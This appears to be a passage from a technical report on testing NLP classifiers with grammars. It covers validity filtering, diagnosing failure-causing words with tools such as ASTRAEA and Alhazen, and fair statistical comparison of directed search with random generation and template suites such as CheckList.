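The second score measures naturalness and needs only the altered text. AEON hides each word in turn and has BERT predict what belongs there. It records the probability that BERT gives to the actual word, and combines the lowest and the average probability:

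$$\text{naturalness} = 0.6 \times \text{lowest} + 0.4 \times \text{average}$$

The threshold is 0.21. The "terrible" sentence scored 0.22, which is reasonable, since it reads well enough.

Filtering with both scores cut the share of false alarms among the failures from 44% to 26%. The naturalness score is the weaker of the two. Given one natural and one unnatural test, it ranks them correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

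For grammar-based tests, neither score should be used with its original threshold. The meaning score would penalize a swap from "CEO" to "cleaner", even though the swap is deliberate. The naturalness score can be too low for sentences that contain names or other interchangeable words. Suppose BERT gives "Mary" a probability of 0.001 in "Mary saw my dog", because hundreds of names would fit, and gives each of the other words 0.3. The lowest probability is 0.001 and the average is about 0.225, so the score is about 0.09 and AEON rejects a natural sentence. A grammar consists largely of interchangeable words, so the tester should set a new threshold using sentences that people have judged.

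### Language models as judges

A tester can also ask a language model whether a sentence is valid. *RARE* (2026), a study of automatically generated questions for testing search systems, shows how such filters can go wrong. Eight researchers judged 240 items for each of two language-model filters. Half of the items had passed the filter and half had not:

| | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
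| Accepted items that people judged faulty | 8 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Rejected items that people judged fine | 51 of 120 | 59 of 120 |

Both filters kept most faulty items out, but nearly half of what they rejected was fine. (The paper also reports that the filters caught 90% and 84% of faulty items. Those figures depend on the even split between accepted and rejected items, and would be lower if the filters accept most items in practice.)

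Rejecting valid sentences does little harm if there are plenty more. It does more harm when the tester wants a failure rate, because the classifier is more likely to mislabel unusual but valid sentences, and the judge is more likely to reject them. Discarding them would make the measured failure rate too low.

If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the judge by two numbers, which carry over to validity as follows. The sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of valid tests that the judge accepts, and the specificity $q_0$ is the share of invalid tests that it rejects. If a share $\theta$ of the tests is really valid, the judge accepts a share

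$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the failing tests, with $q_1 = 0.95$ and $q_0 = 0.70$. Then the true share is 0.50/0.65 = 77%. If $q_0$ were 0.60, it would be 73%, so the correction depends on accurate estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$. These estimates have to come from tests that both people and the judge have assessed, chosen without regard to the judge's verdict.

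*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of human-checked examples for several models unless there is reason to think the judge is equally accurate on all of them. The same applies to test generators, because a judge may be more lenient with one generator's sentences than with another's. When two failure rates are close, a small difference in leniency can change which looks higher.

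### Checking a sample by hand

For a single test campaign, it is often simpler to have people read a sample than to calibrate a judge:

1. Remove duplicates, then draw 100 failing tests at random. If the tests come from several search runs, draw from all of them, since the sentences within one run resemble each other.
2. Draw 100 passing tests as well, and shuffle the two sets together so that the readers don't know which ones failed.
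3. Have at least two people answer separately, for each test, whether the text makes sense, whether the classifier is meant to handle it, and whether the expected answer or relation is right.
4. Discuss the disagreements. If there are many, the questions or the grammar need rewriting.
5. Correct the failure rate.

The passing tests matter because meaningless sentences pass too. Suppose 600 of 2,000 distinct tests fail, a failure rate of 30%. The readers find that 70 of the 100 failing tests and 90 of the 100 passing tests are valid. That implies about 420 valid failures and 1,260 valid passes:

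$$\frac{600 \times 0.7}{600 \times 0.7 + 1{,}400 \times 0.9} = \frac{420}{1{,}680} = 25\%.$$

With samples of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 28%. Removing the invalid failures but leaving the invalid passes in the total would have given a failure rate of 420/2,000, or 21%.

If a sentence is meaningful but its expected answer was wrong and the classifier was right, it should be removed from the failures but kept in the total, because it is still a fair test. Huang and colleagues' false alarms are of this kind. The raw failure rate was 3,262/8,000 = 41%. Removing the 44% of failures that were false alarms leaves about 1,827, or 23% of the tests. (The paper says that only 1,435 tests revealed real errors, but that is the number of false alarms.) The estimate is rough because the workers judged 100 failures from each of five datasets, regardless of each dataset's share of the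 total.

### Finding the words that cause trouble

A list of 420 failures is too long to act on, even after the false ones have been removed. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay say that OGMA can't identify the root cause of an error. ASTRAEA looks for possible causes by finding words with unusual failure rates.

The diagnosis starts from the same failure rate $r_w$ for each word $w$ that steers ASTRAEA's second phase. If $m$ is the median rate in the rule, the word's anomaly index is

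$$a_w = \frac{r_w - m}{\text{median of } |r_v - m| \text{ over all words } v \text{ in the rule}}.$$

ASTRAEA flags the word if the index is above 2 or below −2. Here is the calculation for five occupations with invented rates:

| Occupation | Failure rate | Difference from the median (0.14) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| baker | 0.08 | −0.06 | −1.5 |
| farmer | 0.10 | −0.04 | −1 |
| designer | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
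| engineer | 0.18 | 0.04 | 1 |
| CEO | 0.98 | 0.84 | 21 |

The absolute differences, in order, are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.84, so the denominator is their median, 0.04. The median is a good choice because the extreme value doesn't distort it. If we used the mean and standard deviation instead, which are 0.30 and about 0.34, "CEO" would be only two standard deviations above the mean.

Soremekun and colleagues found a case much like this in NeuralCoref, one of the coreference systems they tested. It linked "CEO" to "he" but not to "she" in 98% of the sentences with that word. The index for "CEO" was 6.5, and every other occupation was between −2 and 2, so the word is easy to spot without statistics.

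They matter for less obvious cases, where the cut-off of 2 flags too much. The formula has the same flaw as the one in ASTRAEA's group-fairness oracle, which it copies. It omits the usual scaling factor of 1.48, so it flags about 18% of normally distributed values instead of the intended 5%. In a list of 40 occupations with nothing wrong, the program would flag about seven. A cut-off of 3 brings the share close to 5%.

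The index has some other weaknesses that a tester should know about:

- If more than half of the words have the same failure rate, which is common when most never fail, the denominator is zero and the index is undefined. The tester can set a minimum, such as 0.02.
- A word can get a high rate by chance if only a few tests contain it.
- The program also flags words with unusually low rates. These may be informative, but they aren't faults.
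- If every occupation fails 60% of the time, none stands out. The cause may then be the sentence structure, so the tester should compute failure rates for structures as well.

### Failures that depend on a combination

Failure rates for single words can miss a fault that depends on two words. In the invented case from the previous section, a sentence fails if it contains both "ate" and "cookie", or both "saw" and "park". "Cookie" and "park" each fail half of the time, and "dog" and "cat" never fail. The median rate is 0.25, and every noun differs from it by exactly 0.25, so the indices are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Both verbs fail 25% of the time. ASTRAEA's diagnosis therefore flags nothing, even though the failures follow a fixed rule.

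Kampmann and colleagues' tool Alhazen, introduced in 2020, was made for combinations. The Debugging Book, an online textbook with an implementation of the tool, describes a loop:

1. Parse the tested inputs with the grammar and record their features. The basic features are whether each alternative of each rule occurs in the derivation tree. For parts of the input that are numbers, the value is also a feature.
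2. Learn a decision tree that separates failing inputs from passing ones.
3. Turn the paths through the decision tree into requirements for new inputs.
4. Generate inputs that meet these requirements, run them, and return to step 1 with the larger set.

For the invented case, the decision tree might look like this:

```
noun is "cookie"?
├── yes: verb is "ate"?
│        ├── yes: FAILS
│        └── no:  passes
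└── no:  noun is "park"?
         ├── yes: verb is "saw"?
         │        ├── yes: FAILS
         │        └── no:  passes
         └── no:  passes
```

Each branch that ends in "FAILS" is a group of failures with a description attached. A tester can read a few sentences from each group instead of hundreds from the full list.

The learning algorithm chooses each question by how well it separates failures from passes. The textbook's implementation displays the Gini impurity, a standard measure of how mixed a group is. If a share $p$ of a group fails, its impurity is $2p(1-p)$. All 96 sentences together have a failure rate of 25% and an impurity of 0.375. Splitting on "cookie" gives 24 sentences with an impurity of 0.5 and 72 with an impurity of 0.278, for a weighted average of 0.333, so the split helps a little. Splitting on the verb first doesn't help, because both groups still fail 25%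 of the time, and the verb becomes useful only once the noun is fixed.

The method can miss a cause that depends on a pair of words. If "ate" caused failures only with "cookie" and "dog", and "saw" only with "park" and "cat", half of the sentences containing any given noun or verb would fail. No first question would look better than any other, so an algorithm that chooses one question at a time might stop without choosing one. Adding every pair of words as a feature solves this for small grammars.

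### What the loop adds

The textbook demonstrates Alhazen on a calculator with a bug that makes the square root function crash for numbers from −42 to −12. The tool starts from one failing input, `sqrt(-16)`, and one passing input, `sqrt(4)`. With a limit of 20 rounds, it produces a tree that predicts a crash if the function is the square root and the number is between about −42.7 and −11.8. This range is nearly right, but the tree also requires the first digit to be 4 or less, which is true of every whole number from 12 to 42 but has nothing to do with the bug. A tree can include such accidental conditions, so it doesn't necessarily explain the fault it describes.

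Generating new inputs removes most of these accidents. Suppose the tester has seen "Mary ate my cookie" fail and "Bob saw my dog" pass. The cause could be the name, the verb, the noun or a combination. Testing new sentences such as "Bob ate my cookie" and "Mary saw my cookie" shows which it is, but a tree learned once from a fixed list is limited to the sentences in that list. The problem is worse after OGMA's search, because all sentences in a run share one structure and many share most of their words.

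The method needs a few adjustments for classifiers. The basic features record whether a word occurs but not where, so "Mary saw my dog" and "my dog saw Mary" look the same. The tester should add features for the subject and the object, and perhaps for sentence length. A word may raise the failure rate from 10% to 40% without causing a failure every time, so a tree that keeps splitting until each group contains only failures or only passes will fit noise. It is better to require at least 20 or 30 sentences in each group, and to check the groups' failure rates on sentences not used to learn the tree.

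A later tool, Avicenna, follows the same loop but learns logical constraints and solves them to generate new inputs. *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) points out that both tools need a specification of the input space, and proposes diagnosing failures from what happens inside the program instead. This has clear advantages for ordinary programs, but a tester with a grammar already has the specification, and a user of a commercial classifier can't see inside it.

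Running the diagnosis once before discarding the invalid sentences is useful because it can reveal faults in the grammar. With Grammar F, for example, the tree might show that sentences fail when a noun phrase replaces the verb. Deleting one alternative from the grammar would fix this.

The last step for a group of valid failures is to test the suspected cause directly. If "CEO" seems responsible, the tester can take 100 failing pairs that contain it, replace it with "designer" in both sentences of each pair, and run them again. If 90 now pass, the word matters in those sentences. If most still fail, "CEO" merely appears alongside the real cause.

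## Measuring the advantage over random generation

A directed search is worth the extra programming only if it finds more errors than random generation from the same grammar. Both main studies compare the two methods, and the directed search does better in both. The size of its advantage depends heavily on what counts as an error and how the tester scores the results.

### OGMA's results

Udeshi and Chattopadhyay compared three methods on each pair of services: random generation, OGMA's search, and the same search without backtracking, which moves to every new sentence even when the old one failed and the new one passes. Each failure rate below is an average over the six main grammars:

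| Services compared | Random generation | OGMA's search | Search without backtracking | OGMA's gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosette and Aylien, topics | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 27% |
| uClassify and Aylien, topics | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 20% |
| Rosette and uClassify, topics | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 54% |
| Google and Rosette, sentiment | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 177% |

The average gain for the three topic pairs was 34%. The largest gain for a single grammar in these experiments was 94%, for Rosette and uClassify on Grammar C.

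The rates count only distinct sentences, and random generation repeats itself more often. For the first pair, it produced about 1,798 distinct sentences per run, compared with OGMA's 1,948. OGMA's lead on that pair is therefore 38% in total failures (1,758 to 1,277), but 27% in failure rate. The 27% figure is fairer because a program that stores its results can skip repeated sentences.

Storing results matters even more for OGMA, because the published algorithm retests the current sentence in every iteration. If the experiments worked this way, 2,000 iterations took about 4,000 evaluations. With 4,000 evaluations, random generation would probably have found more than 2,000 failures for Rosette and Aylien, which is more than OGMA found.

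The study also contains an accidental check on noise. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay ran everything twice, starting once from a passing sentence and once from a failing one. The starting sentence can't influence random generation, yet its average failure rate differed by 1.57% between the two sets of runs. That difference is far too small to explain a gain of 34%, but a gain of 2% or 3% could be noise.

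### Why the search can do worse than random without backtracking

For all three topic pairs, the search without backtracking failed less often than random generation. This looks odd, because that search moves from sentence to sentence without using the results.

This is probably because it never leaves the sentence structure it starts with. It ends up visiting all sentences with that structure about equally often, so its failure rate approaches that structure's failure rate, while the failure rate of random generation is an average over all structures. The topic runs in the table started from passing sentences, which are more likely to have a structure that rarely fails.

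Suppose a grammar has two equally common structures, and that sentences fail 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. Random generation fails 70% of the time. Among passing sentences, 10 in 60 have the first structure and 50 in 60 have the second, so a search that starts from a passing sentence has an expected failure rate of

$$\tfrac16 \times 90\% + \tfrac56 \times 50\% \approx 57\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but the resulting gap is about as large as the one for Rosette and Aylien. In the sentiment experiment, the search without backtracking did better than random generation on five of the six grammars. That would fit if those runs started from failing sentences, but Udeshi and Chattopadhyay don't say whether they did.

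OGMA's full search has the same handicap, so comparing it with random generation mixes the luck of the starting structure with the benefit of staying near failures. Comparing the search with and without backtracking comes closer to isolating that benefit, because both versions keep to one structure. Backtracking raised the failure rate by 56%, 74% and 80% for the three topic pairs. If failures were scattered at random within a structure, backtracking would have made almost no difference. This is the best evidence in the study that failures cluster, provided the two versions started from similar sentences.

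### How much room there is for a gain

A failure rate can't exceed 100%. If random generation fails at a rate $p$ and the search at a rate $d$, the relative gain therefore has a ceiling:

$$\frac{d}{p} - 1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{p} - 1.$$

The rate for uClassify and Aylien is $p = 0.73$, so no search could gain more than 37%. OGMA gained 20%, a little over half of that. For Rosette and Aylien, it gained 27% out of a possible 41%. For Rosette and uClassify, it gained 54% out of a possible 127%, which is by far the largest gain of the three pairs but the smallest share of what was possible.

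That share has a simple meaning. Dividing the gain by its ceiling gives

$$\frac{d - p}{1 - p},$$

the fraction of random generation's passing tests that the search replaced with failing ones. It was 66%, 54% and 43% for the topic pairs and 73% for sentiment.

Relative gain makes the advantage look larger in experiments where random generation rarely causes failures, while the share of the ceiling makes it look larger where random generation often causes them. Reporting both failure rates lets readers calculate either percentage.

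### The 489% figure

The abstract of the study gives a gain of "up to 489%". This comes from the experiment in which Udeshi and Chattopadhyay varied the threshold $J$ for Grammar A, in runs of about 200 tests. The counts are averages over the three pairs of services:

| Threshold J | Failures, random | Failures, OGMA | Gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 of 198 | 41 of 172 | 490% | 2,375% |
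| 0.15 | 47 of 196 | 100 of 189 | 121% | 317% |
| 0.3 | 124 of 200 | 148 of 196 | 22% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 134 of 195 | 168 of 195 | 25% | 46% |
| 0.45 | 187 of 193 | 184 of 196 | −3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 184 of 197 | 189 of 193 | 5% | 7% |

At $J = 0.05$, a sentence fails only if the two services share no label. Random generation seldom finds such sentences, and the search does much better. At $J = 0.45$, nearly every sentence fails, so the search has little room to improve on random generation, and its slightly worse result could easily be due to chance. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay sensibly conclude that their search is most useful when the condition for an error is strict.

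The 489% itself is a shaky number, since it depends on eight random failures. If random generation had happened to find 12, the gain would have been 293%. A standard approximation gives a rough confidence interval. The ratio of the two failure rates is 5.9, and the standard error of its logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac1{41} - \frac1{172} + \frac1{8} - \frac1{198}} \approx 0.37.$$

Multiplying and dividing 5.9 by $e^{1.96 \times 0.37}$ gives a 95% interval from 2.8 to 12, or a gain of 180% to 1,100%.

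This calculation treats the printed averages as raw counts. The three pairs together had about three times as many tests, and pooling them would narrow the interval to between 3.9 and 9. But the pairs aren't independent, since each service belongs to two of them.

More importantly, the formula assumes that the tests are independent, but each test in OGMA's search is a close variant of an earlier one. If the first 20 neighbours of a failing sentence fail, the next 20 will probably fail too, so they add little information. If the 172 tests were worth only 17 independent ones, the interval on the printed counts would run from 2 to 17. The search very probably beat random generation at this threshold, but the data can't show whether it did so by a factor of two or ten.

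### ASTRAEA's second phase

ASTRAEA provides more data and a cleaner comparison. Its second phase draws independent sentences with adjusted word probabilities, so its tests don't form a chain like OGMA's. Over all tasks, 13% of the random tests failed (40,308 of 301,069), and 23% of the directed ones did (62,228 of 272,131). By task, the figures of Soremekun and colleagues add up as follows:

| Task | Random phase | Directed phase | Ratio |
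|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution | 22% | 39% | 1.8 |
| Masked language modelling | 24% | 33% | 1.4 |
| Sentiment analysis | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All tests | 13% | 23% | 1.7 |

The directed phase doubled the failure rate of the sentiment systems, the only text classifiers among the three. Failure rates rose in all 16 reported combinations of task, type of bias and tolerance.

The increase in failure rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Soremekun and colleagues repeated the gender tests for coreference resolution ten times, and the standard deviation of the failure rate was about half a percentage point in both phases. In the main experiment, the rate for these tests rose from 41% to 54% with one grammar and from 25% to 49% with the other.

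The results for masked language modelling show the same threshold effect as OGMA's. A test there fails if the probability of "his" or "her" shifts by more than a tolerance when the occupation changes:

| Tolerance, in percentage points | Random phase | Directed phase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 57% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 41% | 17% |
| 15 | 23% | 31% | 38% |
| 20 | 15% | 27% | 76% |
| 25 | 10% | 22% | 127% |
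| 30 | 7% | 19% | 183% |

The ceiling isn't the explanation this time. At a tolerance of 5 points, the gain could have been as high as 81%. ASTRAEA's relative gain is roughly the variance of the words' failure rates divided by the square of their average. Working backwards from the table, the occupations' failure rates had a standard deviation of about 9 points at both the smallest and the largest tolerance. The average fell from 55% to 7%, so a similar spread mattered far more. (This is only approximate, because the tests swap the occupations themselves.)

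The failure rate of the directed phase excludes the random-phase tests needed to obtain the weights. Together, the two phases found 102,536 violations in 573,200 tests, a failure rate of 18%. Random generation alone would have found about 77,000 violations in the same number of tests, so the gain over random generation is about 34%, rather than the 71% for the directed phase alone. A tester who can reuse the weights, for instance on the next version of the same system, comes closer to 71%.

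Across all the grammars, the directed phase also used 9% fewer words and 20% fewer pairs of sensitive words than the random phase. The random phase therefore gives a more complete answer to a tester who wants to know which occupations cause problems.

### First failures and distinct faults

Failure rate suits a tester who wants a lot of failing sentences, for example as training data. Other testers need something else.

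If a single confirmed failure is enough to delay a release, the relevant measure is the number of tests needed to find one. Random generation with a failure rate of $p$ needs $1/p$ tests on average. At the strictest threshold in OGMA's experiments, 4% of random sentences failed, so random generation would need 25 tests. OGMA needed about the same number when it started from a passing input (25.22 iterations on average), even though the failure rate of random sentences in its experiments was mostly far higher than 4%. By this measure, the search has shown no advantage.

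The number of tests to the first failure is also a noisy measure. At $p = 0.04$, its standard deviation is about 24.5, nearly as large as the average. Estimating the average to within 10% takes about 370 runs, though each run is short.

If the goal is to repair the classifier, the number of distinct faults matters most, and it can rank the methods quite differently. The clearest figures come from ordinary software, where testers can count types of exception. In the comparison of FDLOOP with other generators on ten Java programs, Kirschner and Soremekun report these totals:

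| Method | Exceptions | Types of exception | Total size of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDLOOP, set mainly to find exceptions | 937 | 14 | 180 kB |
| Grammar, probabilities learned from sample files | 449 | 9 | 1,203 kB |
| Grammar, equal probabilities | 328 | 3 | 4 kB |
| Grammar, learned probabilities inverted | 480 | 2 | 187 kB |
| DynaMOSA, a search that uses no grammar | 6 | 5 | 0.2 kB |

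The grammar with inverted probabilities favours whatever is rare in the sample files. It triggered 80 times as many exceptions as DynaMOSA, but only two types of exception, while DynaMOSA triggered five. One of DynaMOSA's exceptions came from an empty input, which no valid JSON grammar can produce.

More tests don't necessarily help either. In a separate experiment on four programs, FDLOOP had triggered 461 exceptions of seven types after 50 rounds, and 1,958 exceptions, still of seven types, after 200. Counting only exceptions would therefore overstate the value of the last 150 rounds.

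The 937 to 328 result against equal probabilities, which this report calls random generation, is less impressive than it looks. The random generator had a depth limit of three, after which it finished each input the shortest way, so its inputs totalled 4 kB. FDLOOP's inputs were about 40 times as large in total and could exercise much more of each program. Kirschner and Soremekun also ran each grammar-based generator only once per file format, so the eight JSON programs apparently all received the same random inputs, while FDLOOP adapted to each program separately. Learned probabilities alone raised the number of types from three to nine, so a large part of FDLOOP's advantage over random generation may come from starting with better probabilities.

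The same could be true for a text classifier. A random generator that mostly produces three-word sentences is a weak baseline, and a tester can strengthen it in minutes by changing the rule probabilities.

### Spreading the tests out instead

Software testers have long argued about whether any method beats random testing by enough to matter. The best-known case is adaptive random testing, which *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traces to a 2001 paper by T. Y. Chen and colleagues. Like OGMA, the method assumes that failing inputs cluster. If they do, passing inputs cluster too, and an input far from all those that have passed is more likely to fail. Adaptive random testing therefore spreads its tests out, while OGMA concentrates them.

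The original version works as follows:

1. Run one random test.
2. If it passes, generate a fixed number of random candidates.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test that has already passed.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, and return to step 2 if it passes.

For sentences with the same structure, the distance can be the number of words that differ. Suppose "Mary saw my dog" and "Bob saw the dog" have passed, and the candidates are "Mary saw the cat" and "John ate a cookie". The first candidate differs from each earlier test in two words and the second in four, so the program runs "John ate a cookie".

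The possible gain is limited, even when the assumption holds perfectly. In the invented case where exactly the sentences with "cookie" fail, random draws need four tests on average to find a failure, while trying each of the four nouns once, in random order, needs 2.5. In general, if the failures fill exactly one of $m$ equally large regions, random draws need $m$ tests on average and visiting each region once, in random order, needs $(m+1)/2$. With 25 regions, that is 25 tests compared with 13. In this setting, spreading the tests can therefore reduce the average number needed to find the first failure by at most half.

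The survey distinguishes three shapes that failing inputs can form: blocks, strips and isolated points. Earlier studies found blocks and strips more often than points, which favors methods that rely on clusters. The "cookie" sentences would be a strip, since one word is fixed and the others can vary. But many experiments in this field are simulations in which the researcher chooses the shape and failure rate in advance, so they can't show how often real failures form blocks or strips.

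In 2011, Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand argued that the apparent effectiveness of adaptive random testing was largely an illusion. Their main objection was that it has to compare every candidate with every earlier test, and random testing can run many more tests in that time. On simple programs that run in microseconds, random testing finds failures long before adaptive random testing does. For the same number of tests, they found adaptive random testing only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure.

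The objection that choosing tests takes too long is weaker for text classifiers, because running the tests takes much longer. With ten candidates per step, choosing 2,000 tests requires about 20 million comparisons of short word lists, which take a computer about a minute. Sending 2,000 sentences to a commercial service at half a second each takes 17 minutes and may cost money. A comparison should still count all the time and money each method uses, and the OGMA and ASTRAEA comparisons would fall short because they leave out OGMA's repeated calls and ASTRAEA's first phase.

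A program can also combine spreading out and staying close by spreading its tests until one fails and then searching near the failure. In Sorokin and colleagues' tests of language-model applications, search beat random generation in nearly all configurations, even when it rewarded distance from earlier failures. The size of that advantage may differ for classifiers.

### A fair comparison

A tester who wants to know whether a directed search is worth using on a particular classifier can find out with a modest experiment:

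1. **Use the same grammar and the same oracle for both methods.** Choose $J$ or the tolerance before seeing any results, because a strict setting favours the search and a lenient one leaves it no room.
2. **Give random generation a fair chance.** Adjust the rule probabilities so that both methods produce sentences of similar length. For a search like OGMA's, add a second baseline that draws random sentences with the same structure as each starting sentence. This separates the effect of the search from the luck of the start.
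3. **Count every call to the classifier.** This includes repeated tests of the current sentence, altered copies, and any random phase that supplies the weights. Let both methods store earlier results, and stop both after the same number of calls.
4. **Repeat the whole run.** Start each run from a new random sentence, and treat a run, not a sentence, as one observation. Suppose ten runs of 200 tests have an average failure rate of 75%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. The 95% confidence interval is then about 64% to 86%. Treating the 2,000 tests as independent would give 73% to 77%, which is far too confident.
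5. **Report more than one measure.** Give both failure rates with the raw counts, the number of calls before the first failure, and the number of distinct faults after 100, 500 and 2,000 calls. To count faults, group the failures by probable cause and include only the causes that a direct swap confirms.
6. **Check a sample from each method for invalid tests.** The readers shouldn't know which method produced a sentence.
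7. **Include the tester's own time.** Writing and debugging a search may take a day, and reading failures takes longer than generating them.

The random runs should come first, because they may show that no further search is needed. If half of the random sentences fail, 200 calls produce about 100 failures, and the tester's time is better spent reading those than finding more. If only one in 100 fails, the same 200 calls produce about two, and a search that starts from those two has a real chance of helping.

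## Comparing grammars with other sources of test sentences

Random generation and directed search draw on the same grammar, so comparing them can't show whether the grammar was worth writing. The tester could produce sentences without a grammar by filling in templates, editing real sentences or asking a language model for new ones.

### Fill-in templates

A template is a sentence with blanks and a list of words for each blank. The best-known tool built on templates is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester starts from a table that crosses linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, with three types of test. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) defines them as follows:

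- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples that check one behavior.
- An invariance test alters the input in a way that shouldn't affect the label, and expects the same answer.
- A directional expectation test alters the input and expects the label to change in a certain way.

In this report's terms, the first type builds the answer into the sentence, and the other two are metamorphic relations. All three work just as well with a grammar.

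One of CheckList's capabilities is that when an opinion has changed, the present opinion counts. Here is a small test for it, written as a grammar:

```
Sentence → "I used to think this airline was" Neg ", but now I think it is" Pos
         | "This airline was" Neg "last year, but these days it is" Pos
Neg      → "bad" | "awful"
Pos      → "good" | "great"
```

The two alternatives in the first rule are templates, and together they give eight sentences that should all be positive. A set of templates is a grammar without recursion, meaning no symbol can lead back to itself.

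For short sentences, a small set of templates can replace a recursive grammar. Without prepositional phrases, the grammar about John, Mary and the dog has only four sentence shapes, since the subject and the object can each be a name or a determiner with a noun. Four templates produce all 722 sentences. If the subject and the object may each take one prepositional phrase, 16 templates produce all 4.7 million. The grammar is easier to change, however, because its structures share rules. To allow an adjective before every noun, the tester edits one rule instead of 15 of the 16 templates.

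The excerpts from ASTRAEA's grammars that Soremekun and colleagues print contain no recursion either, so a tester with enough time could write them out as templates. ASTRAEA counts failures per word and weights the words accordingly, and the same method would work for the words that fill a template's blanks.

Template tests can reveal large differences between classifiers with similar accuracy. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models*, reproduce these CheckList results for two sentiment classifiers built on BERT and its successor RoBERTa:

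| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy on film reviews | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Negated positive statement with neutral words in the middle | 26.0% | 69.8% |
| Question answered with "no" | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Opinion that has changed over time | 81.2% | 89.0% |

An example of the second row would be "I wouldn't say, given that it was a Tuesday, that the flight was good". BERT did much worse on these sentences than randomly guessing positive or negative, so it probably relied on the positive word and ignored the distant negation.

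Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helps people find bugs. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier used it and found new bugs that they could act on, even though they had already tested the classifier extensively. In a second study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs. That is about 1.5 times as many bugs per test, so the gain didn't come only from writing more tests. But the study compared CheckList with working unaided, and CheckList includes both a list of capabilities and a template tool, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Someone writing a grammar can use the same list.

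HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, is a ready-made test suite for a single task, detecting hate speech. Its tests include hateful and harmless uses of slurs, as well as hateful statements and statements that quote hate to denounce it. The harmless cases are essential because a classifier that flags every sentence mentioning a minority would pass many of the hateful tests but fail on neutral and positive statements about the same group.

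### Editing real sentences

A tester who has a collection of text can alter its sentences instead of creating new ones. MT-NLP, a 2020 tool by Ma, Wang and Liu, tests for unfair treatment this way. Soremekun and colleagues report that it needs more than 17,000 sentences to start from.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests why MT-NLP needs so many source sentences. It produced 23 tests from 100 sentiment sentences, because it can only replace words from a small fixed list and many sentences contain none of them. It produced 211 tests from 100 sentences in a hate speech collection, where such words are presumably more common.

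Lee and colleagues' own tool, ALiCT, gets more out of each sentence by using grammar rules to find places where it can add words:

1. The tester describes a capability by conditions that a program can check, such as "fewer than ten words and labelled neutral". The program collects the sentences in a labelled dataset that meet them.
2. If necessary, fixed rules edit these sentences. To negate a negative sentence at the end, for example, ALiCT puts "I thought that" before it and "but it wasn't" after it.
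3. A parser works out which grammar rules each sentence uses. ALiCT compares them with rules from a large collection of parsed English, looking for a rule with the same symbols in the same order plus at least one extra symbol.
4. ALiCT inserts a blank for the extra symbol, and BERT proposes words for it.
5. ALiCT keeps a word if it is the right part of speech, carries no sentiment, and leaves the sentence within the conditions from step 1.

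In their example, the dataset contains the fragment "Or both". The parser analyses "both" as a noun phrase with only a determiner. English noun phrases can also have a determiner followed by a plural noun, so the program adds a blank after "both", and BERT suggests words to fill it, giving "Or both ways" and "Or both things".

The resulting tests are far more varied than template tests. Lee and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when sentences share more of their word sequences, and by counting the distinct grammar rules that a parser needs to analyse the whole suite:

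| Suite | Self-BLEU in samples of 200 | Grammar rules in the largest samples |
|---|---|---|
| CheckList, sentiment | 0.89 | 123 |
| ALiCT, sentiment | 0.42 | 3,392 |
| HateCheck, hate speech | 0.90 | 181 |
| ALiCT, hate speech | 0.30 | 5,134 |

The Self-BLEU comparison is fairer because its samples are the same size. The rule counts for the two template suites don't change between samples of 10,000 and 50,000, presumably because the suites had run out of sentences.

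Nearly all of this variety comes from the real text. The sentiment suite used 3,284 rules without the expansion in steps 3 to 5, which added only 3%. The expansion helped more when Lee and colleagues applied it to a sample of CheckList's sentences, where it raised the number of rules from 21 to 36 and lowered Self-BLEU from 0.89 to 0.76. A tester could apply the same steps to sentences from a hand-written grammar, but would then need to check the added words.

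ALiCT's expected labels are less reliable than those of a careful template. People agreed with 86% of its sentiment labels and 81% to 82% of its hate speech labels. Of the 53 original sentiment sentences with disputed labels, 30 contained phrases that were ambiguous in the dataset itself. One was "The movie is so thoughtlessly assembled", which the dataset scores as fairly positive.

Some of ALiCT's editing rules also look wrong. For the capability "hate expressed using negated positive statement", the published rule puts a phrase like "I do not think that" before any sentence that the dataset labels as not hateful. Taken literally, this rule would turn "the bus is late" into an example of hate speech. Lee and colleagues say that their rules guarantee sentences that fit the capability, but this is true only if the rules describe the capability correctly.

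Even a modest share of wrong labels can spoil a list of failures. Suppose a task has two labels, a share $\ell$ of the expected labels is wrong, and the classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of the sentences, independently of the first kind of mistake. A test then fails when exactly one of the two is wrong, so the share of failures that are false alarms is

$$\frac{\ell(1-e)}{\ell(1-e) + e(1-\ell)}.$$

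If 14% of the expected labels are wrong and the classifier is right 90% of the time, 59% of the failures are false alarms. When the labels are wrong as often as the classifier is, half of the failures are false alarms. As the classifier improves, the labels must become more accurate to keep that share from rising.

ALiCT found more failures than the template suites for 22 of the 25 capabilities that Lee and colleagues tested. The comparison counts failures, so it favours whichever method produces more tests.

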